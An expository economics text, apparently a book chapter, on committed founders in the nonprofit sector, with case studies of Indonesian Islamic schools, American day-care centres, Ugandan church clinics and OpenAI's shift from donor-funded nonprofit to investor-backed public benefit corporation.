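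President Suharto wanted public schools to build a secular national identity by teaching in the national language and promoting Pancasila, the official state ideology. In 1967 and again in 1972, the government tried and failed to persuade Islamic schools to come under state control and teach less religion. It then used an oil windfall to build the new primary schools between 1973 and 1980. Some preachers told parents to keep their children away from these schools and called them schools "in hell", a pun on the official initials.

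The government built more schools in districts where more children were out of school. Islamic schools were already common in those districts, and official figures may have counted some of their pupils as out of school. The programme therefore put the state in direct competition with Islamic schools where they were strongest.

### How the comparison works

Bazzi and colleagues used government registers of every school open in 2019, which include the year each one opened. The registers list 52,398 madrasas, 25,938 Islamic boarding schools, 82,871 Qur'an schools and 219,145 secular schools.

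Their basic method compares changes across districts. Suppose one district got three new public schools per 1,000 children, and the number of Islamic schools opening there each year rose from two to five. Another district got one new public school per 1,000 children, and the number of Islamic schools opening there each year rose from one to two. The first district got two more public schools per 1,000 children and its yearly openings rose by two more, so the estimate would be one extra Islamic school a year for each extra public school per 1,000 children. As in Matsunaga and Yamauchi's study of American states, this comparison removes the effects of permanent local differences and nationwide changes.

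The analysis covers 275 districts from 1960 to 1999. It allows districts' trends to differ with their number of children, enrolment rate and existing number of Islamic schools. A second version reweights districts that got few public schools so that their earlier trend matches that of districts that got many. Bazzi and colleagues also followed more than 80,000 villages and checked what happened in the years after a new public school opened.

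The registers leave out schools that closed before 2019. If Islamic schools in some districts were more likely to survive, they could look as if they had opened more often. Village censuses from 1980 onward don't have this problem, and they also show the increase.

### More Islamic schools

Islamic schools opened at a higher rate where the government had built more public schools. A district with one standard deviation more public school construction had about 1.4 more Islamic school openings a year. This is a large effect, since the average district had only 1.9 openings in 1972.

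The village results show which kinds of school opened.

| Kind of Islamic school | Extra openings a year per 1,000 villages after a public primary school opened | Share of all extra openings |
|---|---|---|
| Primary madrasa | 2.2 | 23% |
| Junior secondary madrasa | 1.7 | 18% |
| Senior secondary madrasa | 0.8 | 8% |
| Boarding school | 1.3 | 14% |
| Qur'an school | 3.5 | 37% |
| All kinds | 9.4 | 100% |

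Over ten years, this comes to roughly one extra Islamic school for every eleven villages. Primary madrasas opened at about twice their usual rate after the public school arrived, and the effect lasted around six years. Openings of junior secondary madrasas increased later and peaked six to nine years after the public school opened, when its first pupils would have finished.

Less than a quarter of the extra schools were primary madrasas, the kind that competed most directly with the new public schools. Qur'an schools made up a larger share, and children could attend them in the afternoon while staying in public school. Some of the apparent resistance to the state was therefore closer to adding religious lessons to a state education.

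Secular private schools responded less. The programme may even have crowded out some secular private primary schools, though the evidence for this is weak. Openings of these schools had already been declining in the districts that later got many public schools. At the junior secondary level, more secular private and public schools did open in districts where the programme had been large.

### Fewer primary pupils, more secondary pupils

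More schools don't necessarily mean more pupils, so Bazzi and colleagues measured attendance using household surveys from 2012 to 2018 covering 839,026 people. They compared people aged 2 to 6 in 1974, who could attend the new public schools from the start, with people aged 12 to 17 that year, who were too old for them.

The table shows the percentage-point change associated with one extra public school per 1,000 children. The first two columns of figures cover everyone, while the last two cover only people whose education ended with a qualification at the level shown.

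| Last school attended | Islamic, as a share of everyone | Change | Islamic, as a share of graduates at that level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.4% | −0.11 | 2.4% | −0.17 |
| Junior secondary | 1.1% | +0.19 | 7.0% | +0.57 |
| Senior secondary | 0.8% | +0.10 | 4.4% | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Any level | 3.1% | +0.17 | 3.8% | +0.11 (not significant) |

The public programme reduced enrolment in Islamic primary schools, as simple substitution would predict, but it raised enrolment in Islamic secondary schools by more. In a separate survey, nearly 80 percent of pupils in Islamic secondary schools had come from public primary schools.

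The last column shows market share. Islamic schools' share of junior secondary graduates rose, but their share of all graduates didn't rise significantly. They gained pupils partly because the whole market was growing. That is still a good result for schools facing one of the largest public building programmes ever, but it doesn't show that they took over part of the state's market.

These percentages are low because the survey recorded only the type of school a person attended last. It missed boarding schools, afternoon lessons and any earlier years in a madrasa. In school records for 2019, Islamic schools had 13 percent of primary pupils and 23 percent of junior secondary pupils. The true effects on Islamic education were therefore probably larger than those in the table.

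### More religion in the timetable

An Islamic school that wanted to win back pupils could have become more like a public school. In a simple model, families are spread evenly along a line from 0, for those who want no religion at school, to 1, for the most devout. The public school is at 0, and each family picks the nearest school. An Islamic school at 0.8 gets every family above 0.4, or 60 percent of them. If it moves to 0.4, it gets every family above 0.2, or 80 percent. An owner who cared only about the number of pupils would therefore teach less religion, while a founder who cared about belief might stay at 0.8 and accept fewer pupils.

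Indonesian madrasas seem to have done the opposite and taught more religion. Bazzi and colleagues had 2018–19 timetables for nearly a fifth of them. They compared madrasas that opened before and after the programme began, in districts with more and fewer new public schools. One extra public school per 1,000 children was associated with 1.3 percentage points more time on religious subjects in the newer primary madrasas. The increase was 2.2 points in junior secondary ones, where religious subjects took up 26 percent of the time on average. At senior secondary level, the estimate was negative but not significant.

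This evidence supports the explanation based on founders with a mission, but not decisively. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2020) set out a model in which religious schools become more religious to attract the most devout families, so ordinary competition could produce the same result. The timetables also date from more than forty years after the programme began, so they can't show what the schools taught in 1975. Bazzi and colleagues present the finding as suggestive.

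### Money from land and rice

The founders' account also has to explain how the schools paid for all this. While the Indonesian government was spending oil money, Islamic groups had a windfall from rice, whose price rose by 280 percent between 1972 and 1973 and stayed high for the rest of the decade. Farmers customarily gave part of their harvest income to religious causes, and some endowed land for schools.

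Bazzi and colleagues divided villages by how well their land suited rice and by how much land people in the district had given to mosques by 1960. In villages with below-average potential on both measures, a new public school led to 1.6 extra Islamic schools a year per 1,000 villages. In villages above average on both, it led to 8.1. (The dividing line is the median, so "average" here means the middle village or district.)

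The gap didn't appear in the 1960s or the 1990s, when rice was cheaper and relations with the government were calmer. The opening of secular private schools didn't depend on endowments either. Both findings suggest that money helped Islamic founders in particular. But a district that had given a lot of land to mosques was probably also more devout, so parents there may have wanted religious schools more. The gap is almost entirely in boarding schools, Qur'an schools and secondary madrasas. For primary madrasas, the estimates are 0.7 and 0.9 extra schools, and neither rice nor endowments made a significant difference.

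Money was limited, and religious groups apparently thought schools were important enough to give up something else for them. Villages with Islamic schools from this period were more likely to collect informal contributions for education, and these seem to have come partly at the expense of roads and bridges. In districts with more new public schools, Islamic schools now have a larger share of endowed land and mosques a smaller one.

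### Did the state crowd religious schools out?

When the state built more schools, religious groups also built more, often in the same villages. This is a problem for the simple version of the government failure account, which treats public and religious schools as substitutes and so predicts that religious groups would have built fewer.

A defender of Weisbrod could reasonably reply that the government supplied more secular education, but a family that wanted a religious school still didn't have one. James would call this differentiated demand. Its effect should be strongest where parents objected most to what the state offered, and the data support this. Exposure to the programme led to more Islamic schooling in districts where Islamic parties had been popular in the 1950s.

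In 1982 the government introduced a standard uniform in public schools, which in effect banned the Islamic veil. Among children born between 1973 and 1987, one extra public school per 1,000 children raised the share whose last school was Islamic by 0.35 percentage points for boys and 0.57 for girls. The effect did not differ significantly between the sexes among those born between 1968 and 1972, who had finished primary school before the ban. Some families seem to have wanted the extra schooling but would not send a daughter to a school where she couldn't wear a veil.

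Excess demand explains much of the growth of Islamic schools at secondary level. The government had created millions of primary graduates and planned to build secondary schools for them, but oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s and it built far fewer than planned. Islamic groups filled part of the gap, mostly without confronting the state. Among villages with a new public primary school, the correlation between later openings of Islamic and public junior secondary schools was only 0.04. Islamic schools did enter the same markets as the state at primary level, but at secondary level the two mostly opened in different places.

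Neither reply fully explains the primary madrasas. If a village already had enough devout families to support one, a new public school wouldn't add more, and it would draw away some of the less devout ones. Yet founders opened primary madrasas soon after the public school arrived, some of them within a year. The new school may have convinced parents who had kept their children at home that education was worthwhile, leading them to look for a religious school. But the timing also fits founders responding to a perceived threat to the faith, as the American bishops had. Both probably happened, but the data don't show how much each contributed.

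Parents' wishes and the shortage of secondary places explain why there was room for more schools. The theory about committed founders is most useful for explaining who met this demand. The supply of these founders, supported by endowments and a rice boom, helps to explain why so many of the schools were Islamic. A for-profit school would have struggled to compete with a madrasa that charged $20 a year and used donated land.

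If these founders wanted to keep Indonesians devout, they may have succeeded. One extra public school per 1,000 children was associated with a 1.1 percentage point rise in Arabic literacy among people young enough to attend, from an average of 34 percent. In a smaller survey of about 1,280 Muslims, the exposed group also prayed more regularly and read the Qur'an more often. Measured Islamic schooling rose by only 0.17 points, too little to explain the change in Arabic literacy by itself. Afternoon Qur'an schools, which the household survey missed, and teaching at home probably also contributed.

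Private schools don't always respond this way. New York City changed how it funded its public schools from 2007, and some of them gained money. Dinerstein and Smith (2015), in *Quantifying the Supply Response of Private Schools to Public Policies*, found that small private schools near the public schools that gained were more likely to close, which is ordinary crowding out. The New York reform improved the budgets of existing schools but didn't produce a wave of new pupils seeking the next level of education. Indonesian founders also had a source of money that grew just as the state began to compete with them. Without the rice boom, more of them might have lost pupils to the public schools.

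## Day-care centres and Ugandan church clinics run by committed founders

A founder who cares about something besides money can charge less than a business and stay open. Indonesia's Islamic groups did this with donated land and a rice boom, but a founder can also do it by giving up profit or hiring staff who will work for less. American day-care centres and Ugandan church clinics are good places to study this advantage because nonprofits compete with businesses in both markets.

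The advantage of having committed founders is real, but there are too few of them to serve everyone. Researchers have also rarely measured anyone's commitment before it could affect the results.

### How a founder can undercut a business

Suppose a day-care place costs $190 a week to provide. A business also needs $10 of profit to satisfy its owner, so it can't charge less than $200 for long. A founder who needs no profit can charge $190. If this founder is a worse manager and spends $195, the centre can still undercut the business by $5. If the centre's costs reach $200, it can no longer undercut the business without losing money, and at $205 it loses $5 a week on every place if it matches the business's price.

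Gifts and cheap labour allow the founder's costs to be higher still. Say donors give $4 a week per place, and the staff accept $6 less per place than they could earn elsewhere. The centre can then match the business even if its costs, at ordinary wages and before gifts, are $210. The general condition, for each place, is

extra cost ≤ profit given up + gifts + wages given up

Somebody pays for each item on the right. A centre that gives up $10 a week on each of its 50 places, and opens 50 weeks a year, gives up $25,000 of profit a year. The founder also needs capital on which no return is due. If each place requires $10,000 of buildings and equipment, $10 a week per place is a return of 5 percent a year. A founder who borrowed all the money at 5 percent would owe that $10 to the bank and have no advantage over the business.

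### Day-care centres that turn families away

The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman developed the idea of the ideological entrepreneur, a founder motivated by beliefs that may be about education or psychology instead of religion. In *Revisiting Theories of Nonprofit Entrepreneurship*, Aligica and Harwick explain that such founders hire people who agree with them because like-minded staff need less supervision and will accept lower pay. Staff accept less partly because they know their work isn't making an owner rich. Such a founder may need only a small tax benefit to choose the nonprofit form.

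In 1986 Rose-Ackerman asked how American day care could remain a mixture of for-profit, nonprofit and public providers. Many nonprofits charged low prices because altruists managed them and donors supported them. But there were too few altruistic managers and donors to serve every family, so these centres rationed their places, and the families they turned away went to other providers. When demand grew, mostly for-profits opened or expanded to meet it.

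Rose-Ackerman compared day care across the American states. Supply responded strongly to demand, for example to the numbers of women with jobs and children in single-parent families. This supports the claim that some providers expand when there is money to be made. The data didn't measure the nonprofit managers' motives, so they don't show that the managers were altruists.

Founders also have to choose between charging less and growing faster. Suppose a town needs 1,000 places and committed founders have only 400. For-profits supply the rest, so the market price is $200 a week. The founders can charge $190 and keep a waiting list, or charge $200 and reinvest the difference. If each new place takes $10,000 of capital, reinvesting pays for 20 in the first year, an increase of 5 percent. A founder who wants to help today's parents might prefer the lower price, while one who wants to spread a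 teaching method might prefer to grow.

If commitment offsets higher costs, some nonprofits in the market should have high costs. *Provision of Child Care Cost Functions for Profit-Making and Not-for-Profit Day Care*, by Mukerjee, Witte and Hollowell, found that nonprofit centres in Massachusetts had higher average costs than for-profit ones at most levels of output. But tax exemption or parents' willingness to pay more could also have kept these centres open.

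Dennis Young, another scholar of nonprofits, looked at an earlier stage, when founders decide what kind of organisation to start. *If Not for Profit, for What?* (1983) argues that people with different aims sort themselves into the industries and legal forms that suit them. If Young is right, some of the difference between nonprofit and for-profit centres comes from the people who choose each form, and changing a centre's legal form while keeping the same manager might have little effect.

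### A founder who values every extra place

Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001), in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector*, give the algebra behind their model of founders who value what they produce. In its simplest version, the founder's satisfaction is

U = ay + π

Here y is output, π is profit, and a is the dollar value the founder puts on each unit of output. If the market price is p, this founder behaves like a business that receives p + a.

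Suppose a centre with y places has weekly costs of 4,000 + 2.5y² dollars, including the ordinary return that investors need. The average cost is lowest at 40 places, where it is $200. For-profits enter whenever the price is higher, so competition keeps it at $200. A founder who values each place at $20 on top of the fee keeps adding places until the next one would cost $220, which happens at 44 places. The centre then costs $8,840 a week and collects $8,800 in fees. The founder or a donor has to cover the remaining $40.

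The same founder would stay in business at any price down to $180. At that price the centre has 40 places and loses $800 a week, which is what providing those places is worth to the founder. If the supply of such founders were unlimited, new centres would keep opening until the price fell below $200 and every for-profit left. Philipson and Lakdawalla therefore infer that where the two kinds of firm exist side by side, committed founders must be scarce. That is plausible, but for-profits may also survive because nonprofits can't raise capital quickly, or because some customers want a different service.

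The model predicts that nonprofits will be larger than for-profits and have higher marginal costs, without being wasteful. The founder in the example deliberately runs 44 places instead of 40. In *The nonprofit sector and industry performance*, Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006) conclude that regulating nonprofits may have little or no effect on the industry as a whole, because most changes happen among the for-profits.

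A founder who cares about output faces a harder choice of legal form in a market with few firms and high profits, because becoming a nonprofit means giving up a lot of money. Once competition has removed those profits, the nondistribution constraint costs nothing. *Nonprofit Production and Competition* therefore predicts that the nonprofit share will rise with the number of firms. It also predicts that the share will fall as public subsidies cover more of the demand. Data on long-term care in the American states from 1989 to 1994 gave some support to these predictions.

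The prediction about subsidies resembles Weisbrod's, but it depends on how much profit a founder would have to give up rather than on whether public provision satisfies donors.

The evidence on size is mixed. Nonprofit hospitals are larger than for-profit ones, as the model predicts, but Malani and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which the for-profits were more than 10 percent larger. They also point out that gifts finance the nonprofits in the model, whereas donations are a tiny part of hospitals' revenue. Their most serious criticism is that the model could produce the same market without altruists, because some owners who care only about money, not output, might run nonprofits for the tax breaks and perks.

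An altruist might also do more good by running a for-profit. The economist Milton Friedman asked why such a person wouldn't earn as much as possible, buy the service from the most efficient firm and give it to the needy. The day-care founder who gives up $25,000 a year could instead earn it and buy 125 weeks of care at $200 a week. Malani and colleagues suggest that the founder may enjoy serving people directly, may not trust what other firms sell, or may be better placed to find those in need. A simpler reply for an ideological founder is that nobody else may be selling the kind of care the founder believes in.

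### When a selfish founder gives up profit

Glaeser and Shleifer explain a founder's choice of legal form without assuming that the founder cares about anyone. In their model, the founder chooses the form, sells a service, and then decides how good to make it. By then the buyer has paid and can't prove in court that the service is poor. Cutting quality saves money, but the founder suffers a penalty of b for each unit of quality below the ideal. This penalty could be a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience.

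A for-profit owner keeps each dollar saved by cutting quality, while a nonprofit founder takes it as perks worth only d, which is less than a dollar. If quality q costs c(q) to produce, the for-profit owner chooses the quality at which c′(q) = b, and the nonprofit founder chooses the higher quality at which d·c′(q) = b. Buyers know this, so they will pay the nonprofit more.

Write q_f and q_n for the two levels of quality, P for the price the nonprofit can charge, and m for the amount buyers will pay for one more unit of quality. The founder does better with a nonprofit if

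(b + m)(q_n − q_f) − [c(q_n) − c(q_f)] > (1 − d)[P − c(q_n)]

The left side is the gain from credibly promising better quality, and the right side is what the founder loses by taking profit as perks instead of cash.

In a numerical example, the ideal quality is 10 and producing quality q costs q²/2 dollars. Buyers pay $100 for the ideal service and $10 less for each missing unit of quality. Each missing unit also does $4 of harm to the owner's or founder's reputation or conscience (b = 4). The nonprofit founder takes profit as perks, which are worth half as much as cash. The for-profit owner chooses a quality of 4, charges $40 and makes a profit of $32. The nonprofit founder chooses 8, charges $80 and makes $48, but the perks are worth only $24 to the founder. After subtracting the harm to reputation or conscience, the for-profit owner gains $8 and the nonprofit founder $16.

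| What buyers would pay for ideal quality | b | Gain from a for-profit | Gain from a nonprofit | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4 | $8 | $16 | Nonprofit |
| $120 | 4 | $28 | $26 | For-profit |
| $150 | 4 | $58 | $41 | For-profit |
| $120 | 5 | $32.50 | $35 | Nonprofit |

For-profit status becomes more attractive when buyers will pay more, because each extra dollar of revenue is worth a dollar to the owner of a for-profit but only 50 cents to the founder of a nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

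Contract failure alone can explain the first three rows, because a selfish founder who fears for their reputation would make the same choices. Altruism may matter when b rises from 4 to 5. If b measures conscience, a more caring founder chooses the nonprofit form in a market where a less caring one would start a business. But the nonprofit's higher price still depends on contract failure. If a court could enforce the promised quality, buyers would have no reason to pay extra for the founder's legal form. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have run a for-profit and still convinced everyone that she would look after the poor. Philipson and Lakdawalla's account of founders, by contrast, doesn't require buyers to be in doubt about anything.

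Gifts also favour the nonprofit form in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. The owner of a for-profit keeps a gift as income and chooses the same quality as before, while a nonprofit spends it on perks for the founder. Each extra perk is worth less than the last, so the founder is then less tempted to cut quality to pay for more. Donors therefore have a reason to prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction, but they will give less as a nonprofit's other income grows. City Year, an American youth service organisation, struggled to find private donors at first, apparently because it already had a lot of public money.

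Prices could help to distinguish the two motives. Malani and colleagues show that contract failure predicts higher prices at nonprofits for services that look the same to a buyer, while altruism predicts equal prices. The low fees and waiting lists that Rose-Ackerman described fit altruism better. A collapse in donations would also help to distinguish the motives, because altruistic nonprofits depend on donations and would disappear, but some nonprofits that reassure buyers could survive.

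The result about high profits is harder to test with conversions. Many nonprofit hospitals became for-profit when insurers were reducing their revenue, which looks like the opposite of what the model predicts. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that doctors may be the ones who enjoy a nonprofit hospital's perks, and that nonprofit status is worth less to them when there is little surplus to spend. If so, both rising and falling profits can explain a conversion, so conversions are weak evidence for the theory.

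### Church clinics in Uganda

Faith-based health care in Uganda is about 125 years old. The country's Catholic, Protestant, Muslim and Orthodox medical bureaus include 62 hospitals and 673 health centres, according to CCIH (2025), a Christian health organisation. They make up a third of the country's hospitals and just under a tenth of its outpatient health centres.

Reinikka and Svensson (2010), in *Working for God?*, used data on individual clinics to study what motivates the religious ones. An earlier version of the study, from 2004, compared religious nonprofit clinics with for-profit and government ones. The religious clinics hired qualified medical staff for less than the market wage, charged patients less than for-profit clinics did, and were more likely to offer services for the poor and services that benefit the wider community.

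Low wages alone could mean that a clinic is a bad employer, or that it offers staff something else, such as housing. Low wages and low prices together suggest that at least some of the savings reached patients. But gifts from abroad could also have kept fees down, and comparing clinics at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

A better test came when the government began giving the religious nonprofit clinics financial aid that wasn't tied to a particular use. Managers who cared mostly about their own comfort could have spent it on offices and allowances, while those who cared about patients would have cut fees or provided more care. The clinics did more laboratory tests for suspected malaria or intestinal worms, lowered their fees, and saw more patients. Reinikka and Svensson found that only the religious clinics increased testing and cut prices.

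This is good evidence that the managers wanted to serve patients, and the studies of day care had no evidence of this kind. It doesn't prove a religious motive. A secular charity might have done the same, and a manager hoping for another grant would have had a reason to spend the first one visibly on patients.

Commitment hadn't made the clinics financially secure, either. Medicus Mundi's *Private not-for-profit health service providers in Uganda* describes an acute crisis in the mid-1990s that led the mission hospitals and health centres to seek closer cooperation with the government. The clinics that Reinikka and Svensson studied had survived partly by finding a new source of money.

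A later study of small faith-based clinics in Uganda, *Do incentives matter when working for god?*, suggests that financial incentives matter even when providers are committed. The clinics were producing less than half of what they could have. When funders began paying them for performance, output and efficiency rose by at least 27 percent, and patients' view of the service didn't seem to get worse.

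The two findings are compatible, because a manager can pass a grant on to patients and also work harder when the next payment depends on it. But low output matters for survival, and a clinic at half its potential would reach only about 64 percent of it by raising output 27 percent. Commitment may keep such a clinic open, just as it lets the day-care founder spend $210 on a place that costs a business $190.

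The saving on wages also depends on what other employers pay. In June 2018 Uganda's Catholic bishops decided to ask the president for more support because a big pay rise for government health workers might destabilise their clinics, according to the Uganda Catholic Medical Bureau (UCMB). In the day-care example, the staff give up $6 per place. If another employer raises its wages so that they could earn $12 more per place, the centre has to ask them to give up twice as much or lose some of its advantage. Staff might leave even if they are as committed as before.

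### Measuring commitment before people choose

Explaining nonprofits by their founders' commitment can be circular. A researcher sees a nonprofit with low prices, concludes that its founder must be committed, and then uses that commitment to explain the nonprofit. Philipson and Lakdawalla come close to this when they infer from the presence of for-profits that committed founders are scarce. Researchers have to measure commitment before the outcome if they want to use it as an explanation.

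Serra, Serneels and Barr (2010), in *Intrinsic motivations and the non-profit health sector*, studied nursing and medical students in Ethiopia. In 2004, before the students took jobs, the researchers asked them to rank eight features of a job. About a third of the nursing students and 13 percent of the medical students ranked the chance to help the poor first. The students also played a game in which they received money and decided how much to give to someone else.

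Three years later, the researchers had complete data on 227 of them. Those who had put helping the poor first were 12 percent more likely to work for a nonprofit, and generosity in the game also predicted nonprofit work. Nonprofits paid these philanthropic workers less than their other staff. This roughly fits the theory in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2004) that an organisation has less need to motivate staff with money when they share its mission.

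However, both measures of motivation lost their predictive power once Serra and colleagues accounted for whether a student had attended a college run by a nonprofit. Committed students may have chosen those colleges, or the colleges may have made their students more committed. The colleges may also have had better contacts with nonprofit employers, in which case motivation may have mattered little.

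A recruitment experiment with health workers in Zambia suggests that it could be a mistake for an organisation to offer less in order to attract committed people. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee randomly varied whether recruitment offers mentioned career benefits. Mentioning them attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less talented. Employers could therefore offer stronger candidates a career without losing those who wanted to serve.

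These studies are about staff. Founders are harder to study because there are few of them and researchers can seldom survey them before they start an organisation. In a chapter in Powell and Bromley, Maitreesh Ghatak notes that economists have paid little attention to the motives of the people who manage or work in nonprofits. The evidence for the theory of committed founders is therefore better on how some nonprofits behave than on why people started them.

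### After the founder leaves

A founder's successors may not share the founder's beliefs. In the table, a founder with b at 5 chooses a nonprofit when buyers would pay $120 for ideal service, but a successor with b at 4 would be $2 better off with a for-profit. The law usually prevents the successor from converting the organisation and pocketing its past profits, so it will probably remain a nonprofit. Its legal form still weakens the incentive to cut quality, but the successor will choose a quality of 8 where the founder chose 10.

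The same problem affects costs. If the day-care centre's next manager or next generation of staff expects ordinary pay, the centre loses savings that had covered its higher costs. It can raise fees, find more gifts or become more efficient. If it has paid off its buildings, it may carry on for years without doing any of these.

Churches have an advantage here because they can keep recruiting people who share their aims. Glaeser and Shleifer add that religious orders that limit their members' consumption make especially good managers of nonprofits, since their members have little use for perks. A secular founder can choose a board of donors, who would also rather see the money spent on the mission. The board can stop a new manager from spending too much on perks, but it will have more trouble finding one who will work for as little as the founder did.

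## OpenAI's move from donations to investors

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By December 2026 it was a taxable company seeking up to $20 billion from investors, although a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still chose its directors. Its stated mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, benefits all of humanity.

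Donations were enough to start OpenAI but far too small for the growth its founders decided it needed two years later. A nonprofit can't sell shares, and that limit explains OpenAI's change of structure better than tax, government failure or the founders' beliefs do, though each explains part of it.

### From gifts to shares

OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk, another founder, thought that sounded hopeless, so he proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't give. In a reply to a lawsuit from Musk, OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Together that is about $135 million, or 13.5 percent of the pledge.

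In early 2017 the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published later in the same dispute show why. Ilya Sutskever, a founder and researcher, explained in June 2017 that a large cluster of computers had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at once, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of processors and run one experiment 100 times bigger than a single machine could manage. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

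OpenAI's immediate costs were still modest. In July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and that extra money wouldn't make the team faster yet. The billions were for later years, because Sutskever expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially. So the nonprofit didn't run out of money in 2017, but its founders could see that it would if they kept to their plan.

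A nonprofit can own a company that sells shares, as some Blue Cross plans did in the 1990s. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a subsidiary whose investors could earn profits only up to a cap. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. Such a cap is a looser version of the nondistribution constraint, which in effect sets the cap at zero.

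In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a shareholder-owned company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

| Period | Legal form | Main source of capital | What the providers could get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | Gifts | Tax relief |
| 2019–2025 | Nonprofit controlling a capped-profit company | Investors | Profits up to a cap |
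| Since October 2025 | Foundation controlling a PBC | Investors | A proportional share of all gains |

When the deal closed, the Foundation had 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires average growth of nearly 17 percent a year.

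Whether this was a fair price for giving up the cap depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and employees had first claim on $1 trillion under the old caps. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas a 26 percent stake gives it $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps but gets only $2.6 trillion from the stake, plus whatever the warrant adds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* covers both his argument and OpenAI's response, which relies on the warrant.

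The new form brought in $122 billion in commitments from investors in March 2026, about 900 times all the gifts the nonprofit had ever received. The deal valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If all of the $122 billion bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. Critics of the restructuring gave a similar figure, close to $200 billion, in September.

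Raising money has since become harder. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, OpenAI wanted $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. It lowered its targets to $20 billion and a $1.25 trillion valuation. It had received about $11 billion by early November and was still looking for the rest in December.

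OpenAI also wants to sell shares to the public. It filed confidentially for this in June 2026, with a first sale possible as early as September, as The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported. The date has moved to the first half of 2027. (Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told a conference in November that the company expected to be ready that year, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.)

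OpenAI could use up as much as $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to press estimates collected by Radar Digital. At that rate, all the donations it ever received would last about 26 hours.

### What tax relief was worth

As a nonprofit, OpenAI gained very little from the income tax exemption, because it had donations and expenses but hardly any profit. It also used Google's computers and later Microsoft's, so it owned less property to exempt than a hospital does.

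The charitable deduction was worth more. At a tax rate of 40 percent, donors who gave $135 million in cash and deducted all of it would have saved about $54 million, so the gifts would have cost them $81 million. The true figure is probably different, because donors face different rates and the law limits how much of their income they can deduct. But even $54 million is small compared with what the founders wanted. At the same rate, donors funding a budget of $2 billion a year would have paid $1.2 billion a year after tax relief, and would not have gotten any of it back.

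Investors get no tax deduction for buying shares, so OpenAI gave up its most valuable tax relief when it changed form, yet it raised far more money without it. This suggests that the relief was much too small to keep a developer with OpenAI's ambitions in the nonprofit form, although it isn't a direct test of the tax account, because nobody repealed the relief.

The Foundation and the company are now taxed differently. KidzSearch's *OpenAI corporate structure*, an encyclopedia page that draws on the nonprofit's tax filings, describes the Foundation as a 501(c)(3) charity. The PBC is taxable despite its public purpose, but it owes little income tax while it is losing money. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, while a report that Radar Digital cites gives about $13.5 billion, including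 pay in shares. A taxable company can usually carry such losses forward and set them against later profits, which further lowers the cost of not being exempt.

Tax exemption may eventually matter more to the Foundation than it did to the original nonprofit. If a taxable company sold $1 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $210 million at the federal rate of 21 percent. The Foundation would owe little or nothing, which would leave it more money for grants but wouldn't help OpenAI build models.

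### Why donors gave so little

The founders described something close to a collective good. If AGI goes well or a disaster is avoided, everyone benefits, including people who never paid for the work. Weisbrod's theory predicts that a charity would do this work if voters weren't willing to fund enough of it, and that the charity would be short of money.

A little algebra shows how short. Let V be what success is worth to one donor, B the total cost of the project, and t the donor's tax rate. Assume that each dollar buys the same amount of success. A donor who cares only about their own benefit will give another dollar if

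V/B ≥ 1 − t

Suppose success is worth $1 billion to a rich donor and the project costs $10 billion. Each dollar given is then worth 10 cents to the donor but costs 60 cents after the deduction. The donor would need to value success at $6 billion before giving made sense. An investor gets no deduction but expects some money back. If each dollar invested brings returns worth R in today's money, the condition becomes

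V/B + R ≥ 1

The same rich person would now invest once R reached 90 cents. So people who won't donate to a project may still invest in it on slightly worse terms than they could get elsewhere.

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the people they had approached showed "appetite for donations" but "very large appetite for investments". Because the same people were more willing to invest than to donate, doubts about whether AGI was possible can't be the whole reason they gave so little. But investors can also draw on much larger pools of money, including other people's, and these people may simply have wanted to get rich.

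Musk's promise may have made the free-riding worse. In Weisbrod's small town, the neighbours who most want a park pay for it because they know it won't open without their money. If one rich neighbour promises to cover any shortfall, the park can open without anyone else's money. According to notes published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained to Brockman in November 2017 about having provided 70 percent of the cash, when several people named as backers on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing.

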